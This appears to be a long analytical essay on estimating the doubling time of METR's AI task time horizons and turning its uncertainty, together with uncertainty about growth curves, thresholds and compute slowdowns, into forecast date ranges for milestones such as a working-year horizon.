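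The width of METR's interval for models released since 2023 is weak evidence that METR used a common draw for all models rather than separate draws. METR counted eleven TH1.1 models as state of the art. If each had an independent error of a factor of two, and their release dates were evenly spaced, the interval around 131 days would run from about 116 to 150 days. METR's interval is wider, from 107 to 161 days, which is what a common draw would produce if the errors of the oldest and newest models were nearly unrelated. The evidence is weak because the real models were neither evenly spaced nor equally uncertain. If METR did make separate draws, its interval is probably too narrow, because models released close together share errors.

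### Errors that tilt the line

An error changes the slope of the line if it grows or shrinks with task length. Suppose METR overestimates the lengths of long tasks more than those of short ones, so that each true doubling of task length appears in its data as a factor of 2.2. Horizons then seem to grow faster than they do, and the measured doubling time is 12% too short.

Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs. For models released in 2024, the horizon doubled every 143 days on METR's suite but about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. The human times for SWE-bench Verified were estimates of how long an engineer who already knew the code would need, and they were especially low for the easiest tasks. That shortened the horizons of weaker models more than those of stronger ones, which may explain much of the difference.

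METR's suite has errors of this kind in both directions. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This probably inflates the horizons of GPT-4-era models and makes growth look slower. METR also counts only successful human attempts, which understates growth because the people it hired failed more than half the time on many of the longest tasks.

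Noise in the human times, by contrast, makes growth look too fast. METR's correction for it made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5, but it lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. If the line depended only on GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, this correction would lengthen the doubling time by 9%, but the effect on a line through a dozen models would be smaller. METR's regularization mistake also made growth look too fast, because it raised the horizons of recent models by more than those of earlier ones. METR published the 131-day figure in January 2026, before it found the mistake. Cutting the newest model's horizon by 20%, the largest change that METR reported, removes about a third of a doubling out of 6.5, so correcting the mistake should lengthen the doubling time by no more than roughly 5%.

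The change from TH1.0 to TH1.1 had a larger effect than any of these. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The lower early points and higher late ones reduced the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which is only just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This change is surprising because, as METR notes, the two suites share many of their tasks. The two doubling-time estimates also used slightly different sets of models, which may account for some of the change.

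Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, which may also have made some of the growth in 2024 look too fast. But growth has stayed fast above that range. The horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every 97 days. With METR's noise-corrected figure for Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 118 days.

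### Carrying the error in human times through to the trend

METR's doubling-time intervals, like those for single horizons, leave out error in the human times. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, included this error. It accounted for tasks with only a few successful attempts, for failed attempts, and for tasks that no one completed and whose human times are estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

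It moved so little because the largest errors affect all models in much the same way. The systematic error that changes horizons by a factor of 2.3 shifts the whole line by 1.2 doublings. Counting failed attempts raises horizons by 0.36 to 0.56 doublings (28 to 47%). Even if the oldest model had the smallest increase and the newest had the largest, total growth would change by only 0.2 doublings. Over the 6.5 doublings since GPT-4, that alters the doubling time by about 3%. Kwa and colleagues were therefore right to be concerned about failed attempts on long tasks, but the effect on the trend is small.

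ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias, which would arise if stronger people attempted the harder tasks. The human times for harder tasks would then be too short relative to those for easier tasks, and METR would underestimate the growth in horizons. If the people who attempted day-long tasks worked twice as fast as those who attempted the shortest ones, the horizon would have doubled 7.5 times since GPT-4 instead of 6.5, and the true doubling time would be 13% shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

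A result that stays within 10% is reassuring only about the human times, because the reanalysis was not designed to test whether METR chose the right tasks, models or years.

### Which years to include

METR has published doubling times for three starting years on two suites. The TH1.1 figure for 2019 onwards combines both suites, because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and used their TH1.0 horizons instead.

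| Suite | Models released | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.0 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166 to 240 |
| TH1.0 | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 |
| TH1.0 | since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 |
| TH1.0 | since 2024 | 109 days | not given |
| TH1.1 and TH1.0 | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | not given |
| TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
| TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | not given |

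On TH1.1, the estimated doubling time is 196 days if the data start in 2019 and 89 days if they start in 2024. Both are outside the interval for models released since 2023. On TH1.0, the estimate for models released since 2024 is below both of the other intervals. Each interval describes how much the estimate would vary with different tasks, for a fixed set of models and years. It doesn't include uncertainty about which years to use, so a forecaster who puts a single interval into a date formula treats that uncertainty as zero.

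Using more years gives a more precise slope, provided that growth was equally fast throughout. If it sped up, the long-run figure is a precise estimate of an average that no longer applies. Starting later avoids this problem but leaves fewer models and fewer doublings, so ordinary scatter can look like a change of pace. (METR's fits also assume that growth within each period was exponential. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found four growth curves that fit the past about equally well.)

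There were signs of a speed-up by early 2025. o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and Kwa and colleagues found growth about 20% faster in 2023–2025 than over the whole period when they left out the shortest tasks. But they had little confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025, which included only seven frontier models. With so few models, estimates for a single year can differ considerably. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 143 days from models released in 2024, while ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for 2024, only slightly faster than the historical rate of about 210 days, and about 135 days for the first part of 2025.

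Other measures also show a change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for breaks in the trend on several measures of AI ability and found acceleration on three, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can check answers in these fields automatically, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Progress did not accelerate in the same way on WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools. Epoch AI cautions that this measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the test could easily have missed a break.

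METR's tasks are mostly automatically scored programming tasks, so Epoch AI's results make a real speed-up on them more plausible. The trend since 2023 is therefore a better guide than the trend since 2019 for forecasting METR's own measure. The case for using the more recent trend is weaker for AI research as a whole, since some of that work is hard to check automatically and AI progress on it may not have sped up as much.

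The recent pace could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January 2026 update, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, still equivalent to tenfold growth a year.

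Some forecasters quote a range that covers both periods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a doubling time of four to seven months, which roughly matches METR's estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2019. A more explicit method is to assign a probability to each period and draw doubling times from each in that proportion. For example, a forecaster might take 80% of the draws from a distribution around 131 days, for the period since 2023, and 20% from one around 196 days, for the period since 2019. These weights are judgements, but readers can see them and disagree.

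### Few models, chosen for being the best

METR fits the trend only to frontier models, so it has to decide which models count. On TH1.1, GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version. The November version therefore set a record by six seconds, although the intervals for both are several minutes wide. Adding the November version to the five-model example shortens the doubling time from 151 days to 137, because with it included, horizons barely grow in 2023 and the later growth has to be steeper.

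The bootstrap does not capture this sensitivity because it resamples tasks and attempts but keeps the same models. Companies improve their models in uneven steps, and a slightly different set of releases would have given a different line. Kwa and colleagues did resample the models in a separate check of how far different errors could shift a forecast date, but the 166-to-240-day interval does not include that variation.

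Choosing record-holders also tends to make the points on the frontier slightly too high, because a model is more likely to count as the new best if METR happens to overestimate its horizon. If this bias is constant, it only moves the line up. But it probably grows as models approach the longest tasks in a suite, because the error in their horizons increases, and this makes growth look too fast.

Missing models can also change the slope of the trend line. METR warns that its record of the most capable models is incomplete because it has limited capacity and skips some releases. After its update of 8 May 2026, METR's page had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The trend also uses public announcement dates, so if companies begin to hold back their best models for longer, the growth in public models' horizons will slow even if research does not.

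### The November 2026 estimate

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is within the TH1.1 interval of 107 to 161 days for models released since 2023, near the lower end, and between the TH1.1 estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. Because the new figure comes from newer models and harder tasks, this agreement is good evidence that the fast pace was not peculiar to the TH1.1 suite.

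If the new estimate has about the same proportional uncertainty as the 131-day figure, its 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 4.4 months. That is a reasonable working range for error from the choice of tasks. It doesn't include doubt about the years, the selection of models or whether growth will continue at the same rate.

Combining horizons from different suites is an unreliable way to estimate recent growth. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on TH1.1 in February 2026, and the best public models reached 27 hours on the new tasks. If the 27-hour model came out in October, these two figures give a doubling time of about seven months, nearly twice METR's estimate. With the noise-corrected horizon for Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives four and a half months. Most of the apparent slowdown could therefore come from an error in the Opus 4.6 measurement, and the rest from differences between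 the suites.

METR's hybrid trend for 2019 onwards also combines two suites, but the risk is smaller because the trend covers more than twelve doublings. An error of half a doubling where the suites join would change the estimated doubling time by only about 4%.

### A poorly determined doubling time

The range is much wider when these conditions fail, as they do in the study of GPT-6 Astra without a written chain of reasoning. In one version of its analysis, the doubling time for horizons without written reasoning is 319 days, with a range from 155 to 612. The upper end is about four times the lower end, compared with one and a half times for METR's TH1.1 estimate of the doubling time since 2023.

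Astra's horizon, the newest point on the chart, is a weak part of that trend. When the study added imaginary failures on longer benchmarks, the horizon fell by three doublings, or more than two and a half years of progress at 319 days per doubling. An error that large at one end of the trend can change the slope considerably, and no other model has a similar error to offset it. Over two years, a doubling time of 612 days would slightly more than double the horizon, while one of 155 days would multiply it by 26.

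## How to turn a doubling-time range into a date range

If growth stays exponential, METR's November 2026 figures imply that the time horizon would reach one working year (2,000 hours) in about 22 months. Error in the doubling time alone gives a range of 18 to 28 months. Adding error in the current horizon and modest ups and downs in future progress widens the range to about 15 to 35 months.

### How each error reaches the date

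Let T be the wait, D the doubling time, H the current horizon and H* the threshold horizon. Then

T = D × N, where N = log₂(H* / H)

If D is one month too short, T is N months too short. If H is twice its true value, N is too low by one, and T is one doubling time too short, whatever the threshold.

The worked example starts from the 27-hour time horizon and 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported, and counts every wait from the release of the 27-hour model. It uses a doubling-time range of 2.9 to 4.4 months, found by applying the percentage error of METR's TH1.1 estimate (18% below to 23% above) to the 3.6 months.

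| Threshold | Doublings remaining | Wait (months) | Range from doubling-time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 | 7.7 to 11.6 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 | 18 to 28 |
| 125 working years (250,000 hours) | 13.2 | 47 | 39 to 58 |

Uncertainty of a factor of two either way in the current horizon spreads the dates over 7.2 months in every row. The doubling-time error spreads them over about 4 months in the first row, 9 in the second and 20 in the third. The two spreads are equal at a threshold of about 780 hours, or between four and five working months.

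Uncertainty about the current horizon matters more when the starting model is poorly measured. Cotra gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans 3.6 doublings. At the present pace, that is 13 months, longer than the expected wait for the working-month threshold. With a starting point this uncertain, the current horizon would be a larger source of error than the doubling time for any threshold below about six working years.

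In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues made a similar comparison. They started from o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, and used a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, a horizon of one working month was eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. A doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years, but halving o1's horizon would add only 0.6 years. They concluded that long-range forecasts are much more sensitive to the growth rate than to constant factors in the horizon.

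That is correct for errors of equal size, but the error in the horizon is likely to be larger than the error in the doubling time. A factor of two is an ordinary error for one model's horizon, whereas the 95% interval for the doubling time was only about 19% either way. On a wait of 4.8 years, a 19% error in the doubling time moves the date by 0.9 years, and a factor-of-two error in o1's horizon moves it by 0.6 years, so a forecaster could not have ignored o1's horizon.

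### Combining the two errors

For fairly small errors, the variance of the wait (the square of its standard deviation) is

Var(T) ≈ N² × Var(D) + D² × Var(L) − 2 × N × D × Cov(D, L)

where L is log₂ of the current horizon. The covariance, Cov(D, L), is zero if the two errors are unrelated. It is negative if overestimates of the horizon tend to come with underestimates of the doubling time, and the minus sign in the formula then makes the last term positive.

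In the worked example, the doubling time has a standard deviation of about 0.38 months. If the horizon is known to within a factor of two at 95% confidence, its standard deviation is 0.51 doublings. Reaching the working-year threshold takes 6.2 doublings at 3.6 months each, so the doubling time adds 6.2 × 0.38 = 2.4 months of uncertainty to the wait and the horizon adds 3.6 × 0.51 = 1.8 months. If the two errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of the wait is √(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3.0 months, and the 95% range extends about 5.9 months either side of the central estimate.

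Errors in the forecast's starting point and growth rate are related because the newest model is both the starting point and the last point on the trend line. If METR overrates that model, the forecast starts too close to the threshold and uses too high a growth rate, and both errors make the date too early.

The five-model line from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 shows the effect. Moving only Opus 4.5's horizon from the bottom of its interval to the top shortens the fitted doubling time from 163 days to 138. If the doubling time is held at its central value of 151 days, the wait from Opus 4.5 to a one-month horizon ranges from 19 to 29 months. If the doubling time changes with the horizon, the wait ranges from 17 to 31 months, a spread more than a third wider.

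If the five horizons had equal and independent errors, the correlation between the newest model's error and the error in the slope would be 0.41. For eleven evenly spaced models, it would be 0.48. The correlation is higher if the newest model has the largest error, as it usually does when models approach the limits of a suite, so 0.5 is a reasonable assumption. In the worked example, this raises the standard deviation of the working-year wait from 3.0 months to 3.6 and widens the 95% range to about 7.1 months either way.

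In moving from TH1.0 to TH1.1, METR changed both the starting point and the slope, raising its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon and shortening the doubling time. Counting from GPT-5, a one-month horizon is 34 months away under the old figures and 24 under the new ones. The higher starting horizon alone would have cut the wait by 3.4 months, and the shorter doubling time alone by 7.0. Together they cut it by 9.7 months, nearly the sum of the two.

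The regularization mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had the same pattern. Suppose a similar mistake made the 27-hour figure 25% too high and the doubling time 5% too short. The projected date for one working year would then be about 2.3 months too early. Roughly half of that error would come from the 27-hour starting point and half from the doubling time.

Some errors affect only the trend line's starting point. ErnestScribbler's systematic error in human times shifts the whole line by 1.2 doublings, which moves every date by 4.3 months. The dates don't move if the forecaster chose the threshold on the same distorted scale, for example by judging how many METR hours a coding job requires instead of how many real hours.

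A forecaster can also start from the fitted line's value on the newest model's release date instead of from that model's own horizon. In the five-model example, with equal and independent errors, this reduces the error in the starting point by about 40%. But if the newest model is truly ahead of the trend, this approach ignores that jump in ability.

### Why the range is longer on the late side

The doubling time is one divided by the slope of the trend line, so lowering the slope delays the date more than raising it by the same amount brings the date forward. In the worked example, the slope is 0.278 doublings a month. If it is 20% higher, the working-year threshold arrives 3.7 months earlier, and if it is 20% lower, 5.6 months later. If the slope is 50% higher or lower, the threshold arrives 7.5 months earlier or 22 months later, respectively. As the slope approaches zero, the wait grows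 without limit.

The variance formula misses this because it approximates the curved relation between slope and date with a straight line, which makes the range symmetric. Fieller's method avoids that approximation. Its range includes every date on which the threshold lies inside the trend line's error band. On a chart, the band widens into the future, and a horizontal line at the threshold enters it at the earliest plausible date and leaves it at the latest.

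With n for the number of doublings that the central trend predicts by a given date, the method keeps every date for which

(N − n)² ≤ a² + 2 × r × a × b × n + b² × n²

The left side is the squared distance between the central line and the threshold on that date. The right side is the squared half-width of the band. Here a is the error range of the current horizon in doublings (1 for a factor of two), b is the error range of the slope (0.2 for 20% either way, which is close to the TH1.1 interval), and r is the correlation between the two errors.

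Setting the two sides equal gives a quadratic equation in n, and its two solutions give the earliest and latest dates. For one working year with r = 0, the solutions are 4.8 and 8.1 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the range is 17 to 29 months. On the later date, the central line is 1.9 doublings past the threshold, which matches the band's half-width, √(1 + 0.04 × 8.1²) = 1.9.

| Threshold | Wait (months) | 95% range, unrelated errors | 95% range, correlation 0.5 |
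|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 9.5 | 5.7 to 14.0 | 5.2 to 15.2 |
| One working year | 22 | 17 to 29 | 16 to 31 |
| 125 working years | 47 | 39 to 60 | 38 to 62 |

Including the current horizon more than doubles the width of the first range but makes much less difference to the last. All the ranges extend further on the late side.

If b is 1 or more, the error band includes a flat trend. The data then cannot rule out that the threshold is never reached, so Fieller's method gives no latest date. For METR's main trend, b is far below 1, but it can be near 1 for a trend fitted to three or four scattered models.

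The long late side also makes the average date a poor summary. If a slope of zero is possible, the chance of waiting longer than t falls only in proportion to 1/t for large t, so the average wait is infinite. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, derived the same rule for a different model, in which AI progress speeds up AI research. In that model, capability reaches infinity at a finite date whenever a certain growth exponent is above zero. If values just above zero are plausible, the average wait is infinite even when capability is certain to reach infinity at a finite date. This has no practical effect in the worked example, where zero is about ten standard deviations from the central slope, but a median and percentiles are reliable in either case, unlike an average.

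### Error in the line and scatter around it

All these ranges cover only error in the trend line's estimated height and slope, as if every future model would lie exactly on the true line. But a company may release a model well ahead of the trend, or half a year may pass without a new record. A prediction interval, the range for when a model will actually reach the threshold, has to include this scatter too.

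How much deviations from the trend widen the date range depends on whether they last. In an ordinary regression they are temporary, so knowing that one model is half a doubling above the trend line doesn't help predict where the next will fall relative to it. Scatter of half a doubling then moves any date by about 1.8 months. In a random walk, progress continues from the last model's actual level, so deviations accumulate.

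Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied random walks of this second kind, using the costs of many technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is

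K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the trend rate exactly. The second comes from error in the estimated rate. Because that error recurs every year, its contribution to the variance grows with the square of the forecast horizon. The terms are equal when τ = m, so error in the rate contributes more than future shocks once the horizon is longer than the period the data cover. If K is also estimated, the variance increases by a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five yearly changes.

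Farmer and Lafond tested this by making forecasts from past data and comparing them with what happened next. They started with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 with statistically significant improvement. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of cost data.

The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but they were larger. The observed squared errors were about twice what the formula gave with independent yearly shocks, so the ranges needed to be about 1.4 times as wide. Farmer and Lafond got a good match by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next. They chose the strength of this carry-over, 0.63, to fit the forecast errors. Estimates from the cost data averaged only about 0.25, so the higher value may also correct for other faults in the model.

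Two more results bear on AI forecasts. Over long periods, progress was slightly slower than the trends predicted, though the difference was not significant for forecasts of up to 11 years. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. For transistors, the yearly shocks were about half as large as the yearly improvement, and for DNA sequencing they were about as large as the improvement.

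The test somewhat favours trend extrapolation, because the study used each technology's whole history to decide whether it was improving, so a technology that improved for a decade and then stalled could be left out. The study also looked at costs, which are easier to measure than AI ability. Still, it tested the method's forecasts against data the method had not been fitted to, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to one past trend.

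At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon doubles 3.3 times a year, so shocks half that size would be 1.7 doublings a year. METR's recent estimates suggest smaller shocks, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the furthest of the five models from the fitted line, is only about half a doubling away from it. With a trend based on about three and a half years of data, shocks of half a doubling a year widen the 95% range for reaching a time horizon of one working year from 16–31 months to 15–35, and shocks of one doubling a year widen it to 13–45. The size of the shocks therefore matters at least as much as the measurement errors, but METR's few data points allow only a rough estimate of it.

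Farmer and Lafond also found that a random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average than a regression line, especially over short periods. This favours starting the forecast from the newest model's measured horizon instead of the fitted line. But METR's newest measurement often has a large error, and any gap from the line caused by that error will not last. A starting point between the two is a sensible compromise.

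Forecasting AI progress from a measure of effort, such as computing power or research spending, instead of from calendar time may not narrow the date range much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. The production-based forecasts were only slightly better, and in the vast majority of cases the two methods made errors in the same direction and of similar size.

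### A Monte Carlo procedure

The formulas become awkward once a forecast has more than a few uncertain inputs. A Monte Carlo simulation draws the inputs at random many times and collects the resulting dates. For the worked example the steps are:

1. Define the event and the starting date. Here the event is the first public model with a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, and the clock starts when the 27-hour model comes out.
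2. Draw the current horizon and the slope together. With METR's data, take both from the same bootstrap resample. With only published summaries, draw log₂ of the horizon and the slope from a joint normal distribution with a correlation of about 0.5. The means are 4.75 doublings and 0.278 doublings a month, and the standard deviations are 0.51 and 0.028.
3. Add the slope error that comes from past shocks, which a bootstrap over tasks leaves out. With shocks of half a doubling a year and three and a half years of data, its standard deviation is about 0.022 doublings a month. Keep the resulting slope for the whole run.
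4. Draw the threshold and the shape of the growth curve. In this example they stay at 2,000 hours and exponential, so the result is a date for the horizon only. A date for AC or SAR needs a distribution for each.
5. Move forward one month at a time, adding the slope and a new random shock with a standard deviation of 0.14 doublings. Record the first month in which the horizon reaches the threshold. If that has not happened after 50 years, record the run as "not reached".
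6. Repeat 10,000 times. Sort the dates, put the "not reached" runs last, and read off the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.
7. Fix one input at its central value, run the simulation again and note how much the range narrows. Do this for each input in turn.

The formulas above give percentiles of about 17, 22 and 30 months for this example, so a simulation with very different results probably contains a mistake. If the 27-hour model came out in October 2026, these percentiles correspond to March 2028, August 2028 and April 2029.

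The last step is to identify the measurement that would improve the forecast most. Tadepalli did a similar analysis for a different question, whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power and a fixed number of human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulation runs. Learning the rate of efficiency progress, meaning how quickly the computing power AI needs for the same work falls, would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer. Learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress had a sustained acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. This breakdown is more useful than the 49% figure alone because it shows which new data could change the answer.

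### Common mistakes and their signs

Most mistakes in these simulations leave a visible sign in the output.

- Drawing a new doubling time for every doubling lets the errors cancel out. The 95% range for one working year shrinks from 18–28 months to about 20–24, and the percentage error falls as the threshold rises. With one doubling time per run, the percentage error stays constant.
- Fixing the current horizon at 27 hours gives very narrow ranges for nearby thresholds. A threshold of 54 hours, for example, gets a range of 2.9 to 4.4 months, although a factor-of-two error could mean that the current model is already there.
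- Drawing the horizon and the slope separately makes the range too narrow. A scatter plot of the draws then shows no relation between the two.
- Drawing slopes from a distribution that extends below zero produces dates before the starting date. It also produces a few enormous waits, so the average changes greatly from one simulation to the next.
- Dropping the runs that never reach the threshold cuts off the late side of the range. The list of dates is then shorter than the number of runs.
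- Treating the ends of a 95% interval as the 10th and 90th percentiles makes the range about one and a half times too wide. The middle 95% of the drawn doubling times should run from 2.9 to 4.4 months.
- Using natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms gives a wait of 15.5 months for one working year. Putting that wait back into the growth formula gives a horizon of about 530 hours instead of 2,000.
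- Counting calendar hours instead of working hours makes a year 8,760 hours long. Every threshold stated in months or years then arrives 7.7 months late.
- Entering a doubling time into a model that defines it differently shifts all the dates. Under exponential growth the definitions agree, but under accelerating growth they do not. In one example from Li and colleagues, a model that starts at a pace equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months completes its first doubling in 3.9 months and reaches infinity after 16.7. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the model reaches infinity after 19.0. To detect the mismatch, compare the first simulated doubling with the doubling time that went in.

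## How to include uncertainty about the growth curve and the threshold

The range of 15 to 35 months for reaching a working-year horizon assumes exponential growth and a threshold of exactly 2,000 hours. A forecaster has to replace both assumptions with distributions to get a date for automated AI research. Uncertainty about the threshold matters most for thresholds of a month or a year, while uncertainty about the growth curve matters most for thresholds of a century or more.

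### Four curves that fit the same data

In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss tested whether METR's results can distinguish between growth curves. He combined METR's success curves and trend line in one Bayesian model, similar to those used to score exams whose questions vary in difficulty. Each system has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but it also varies randomly between tasks, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty.

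Moss then modelled the growth of ability with four curves. A straight line gives exponential growth in the time horizon, and a quadratic gives superexponential growth. A power law can speed up or slow down, and an S-shaped "saturating" curve levels off. All four fitted the TH1.1 data about equally well, but they gave very different dates for a 50% horizon of one month or 125 years.

| Curve | One month: mean | One month: 95% credible interval | 125 years: mean | 125 years: 95% credible interval |
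|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 to May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 to Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 to Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 to Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 to Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 to Jan 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never | – |

For a 125-year threshold, the exponential and quadratic intervals overlap by only nine months, and each curve's mean date falls outside the other's interval. If a forecaster gives the two curves equal weight, the variance of the date is the average of the curves' variances plus the variance between their means. The standard deviations are about 7 and 11 months and the means are 31 months apart, so the choice of curve accounts for 73% of the variance. For a one-month threshold, it accounts for 58%.

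These dates are not directly comparable with the worked example. Starting from METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, a doubling time of 4.3 months (also Moss's estimate for the exponential curve) gives a horizon of 167 working hours in about September 2027, a year before his date. He probably counted a month as about 730 calendar hours, which would explain nine months of the difference.

The saturating curve is easy to overlook because it produces no dates. A forecaster who weighted all four curves equally would have to assign a probability of nearly 25% to the horizon never reaching one month. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 is evidence against a ceiling just above the early-2026 level, but it cannot rule out a higher one.

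Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's 2025 paper, replied to Moss that some of the curves would probably fit METR's older results badly. He guessed that the exponential and a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted the curves to all the data and found that they still fit about equally well. The older models added a visible kink, which no single smooth curve fits well. Moss prefers to forecast from the recent data alone, which leaves fewer years for detecting a bend.

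Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. His estimate of that date hardly moved from his starting assumption, so METR's data contain almost no information about it. His intervals leave out error in the human times, but ErnestScribbler's results suggest this error probably matters much less than the choice of curve.

### The doubling difficulty growth factor

The AI Futures Model represents much of this uncertainty with one parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor. If the factor is d, each doubling of the time horizon requires d times as much progress as the one before. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate, the time needed for N doublings is

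D × (1 − d^N) / (1 − d)

where D is the length of the first doubling. When d is 1, growth is exponential and the time is D × N. When d is below 1, the total can never exceed D / (1 − d), so the horizon reaches infinity at that point. The table applies the formula to the worked example, with a current horizon of 27 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months.

| d | Months to one working month | Months to one working year | Months to 125 working years | Months to infinity |
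|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 14 | 17 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 17 | 27 | 36 |
| 1 | 9 | 22 | 47 | never |
| 1.1 | 10 | 29 | 90 | never |

Changing d from 0.8 to 1.1 moves the nearest threshold by about two months and the furthest by six years. This sensitivity explains why d alone can move AC from 2028 to 2050, the range Kwa pointed out for METR. There is little data with which to estimate d precisely.

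The effect of assuming exponential growth also depends on the current doubling time. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo reports that switching his version of the model to exponential growth delayed AC by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, the model still reached AC in 2030 under exponential growth.

The main argument for a factor below 1 is theoretical. An AI that could do work of any length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. This argument is sound if such an AI is possible and the horizon is still a meaningful measure for very long tasks. But growth could stay exponential until after AI research is automated.

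Kokotajlo prefers a superexponential curve on theoretical grounds, but in December 2025 he leaned against reading the faster growth since 2024 as the start of the bend. He pointed out that progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where the infinite-horizon argument does not apply, and that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing at the same rate. Epoch AI's finding of faster progress in programming and mathematics fits his explanation.

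A bend could also come from the scale itself. If there is another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, like the one Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons will rise sharply while systems cross it, even if their ability improves steadily.

### Slower growth in computing power

Growth could also slow down, because the computing power behind it may not keep growing so fast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much this would slow the time horizon. Their model has two equations:

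time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is the computing power used for training, E is the computing power used for experiments, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. F is an unknown function. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If C and E also grow at the same rate, then

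growth rate of horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of computing power

where e is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and computing power both grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that e was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth rate of the horizon and doubles the doubling time.

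Whitfill and colleagues tested whether e is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same while the computing power varies. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. This evidence is limited because it covers only two families and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. If the flattening is real, a slowdown would cause a longer delay, so that a one-week horizon, for example, would come seven years late instead of two.

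The forecast used OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which computing power grows at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The same horizon at 80% success arrives seven years later than the trend implies. The delays are longer for more demanding milestones because more of the growth they require happens after the slowdown.

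Progress has since been faster than those dates assumed. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach one working month in the summer of 2027, before the projected slowdown, but the proportional rule still matters for later thresholds. Suppose the 27-hour model came out in October 2026 and the growth rate of computing power halves in January 2028, so each doubling then takes 7.2 months. The wait for a horizon of one working year rises from 22 months to 30, and the wait for 125 working years rises from 47 months to 80.

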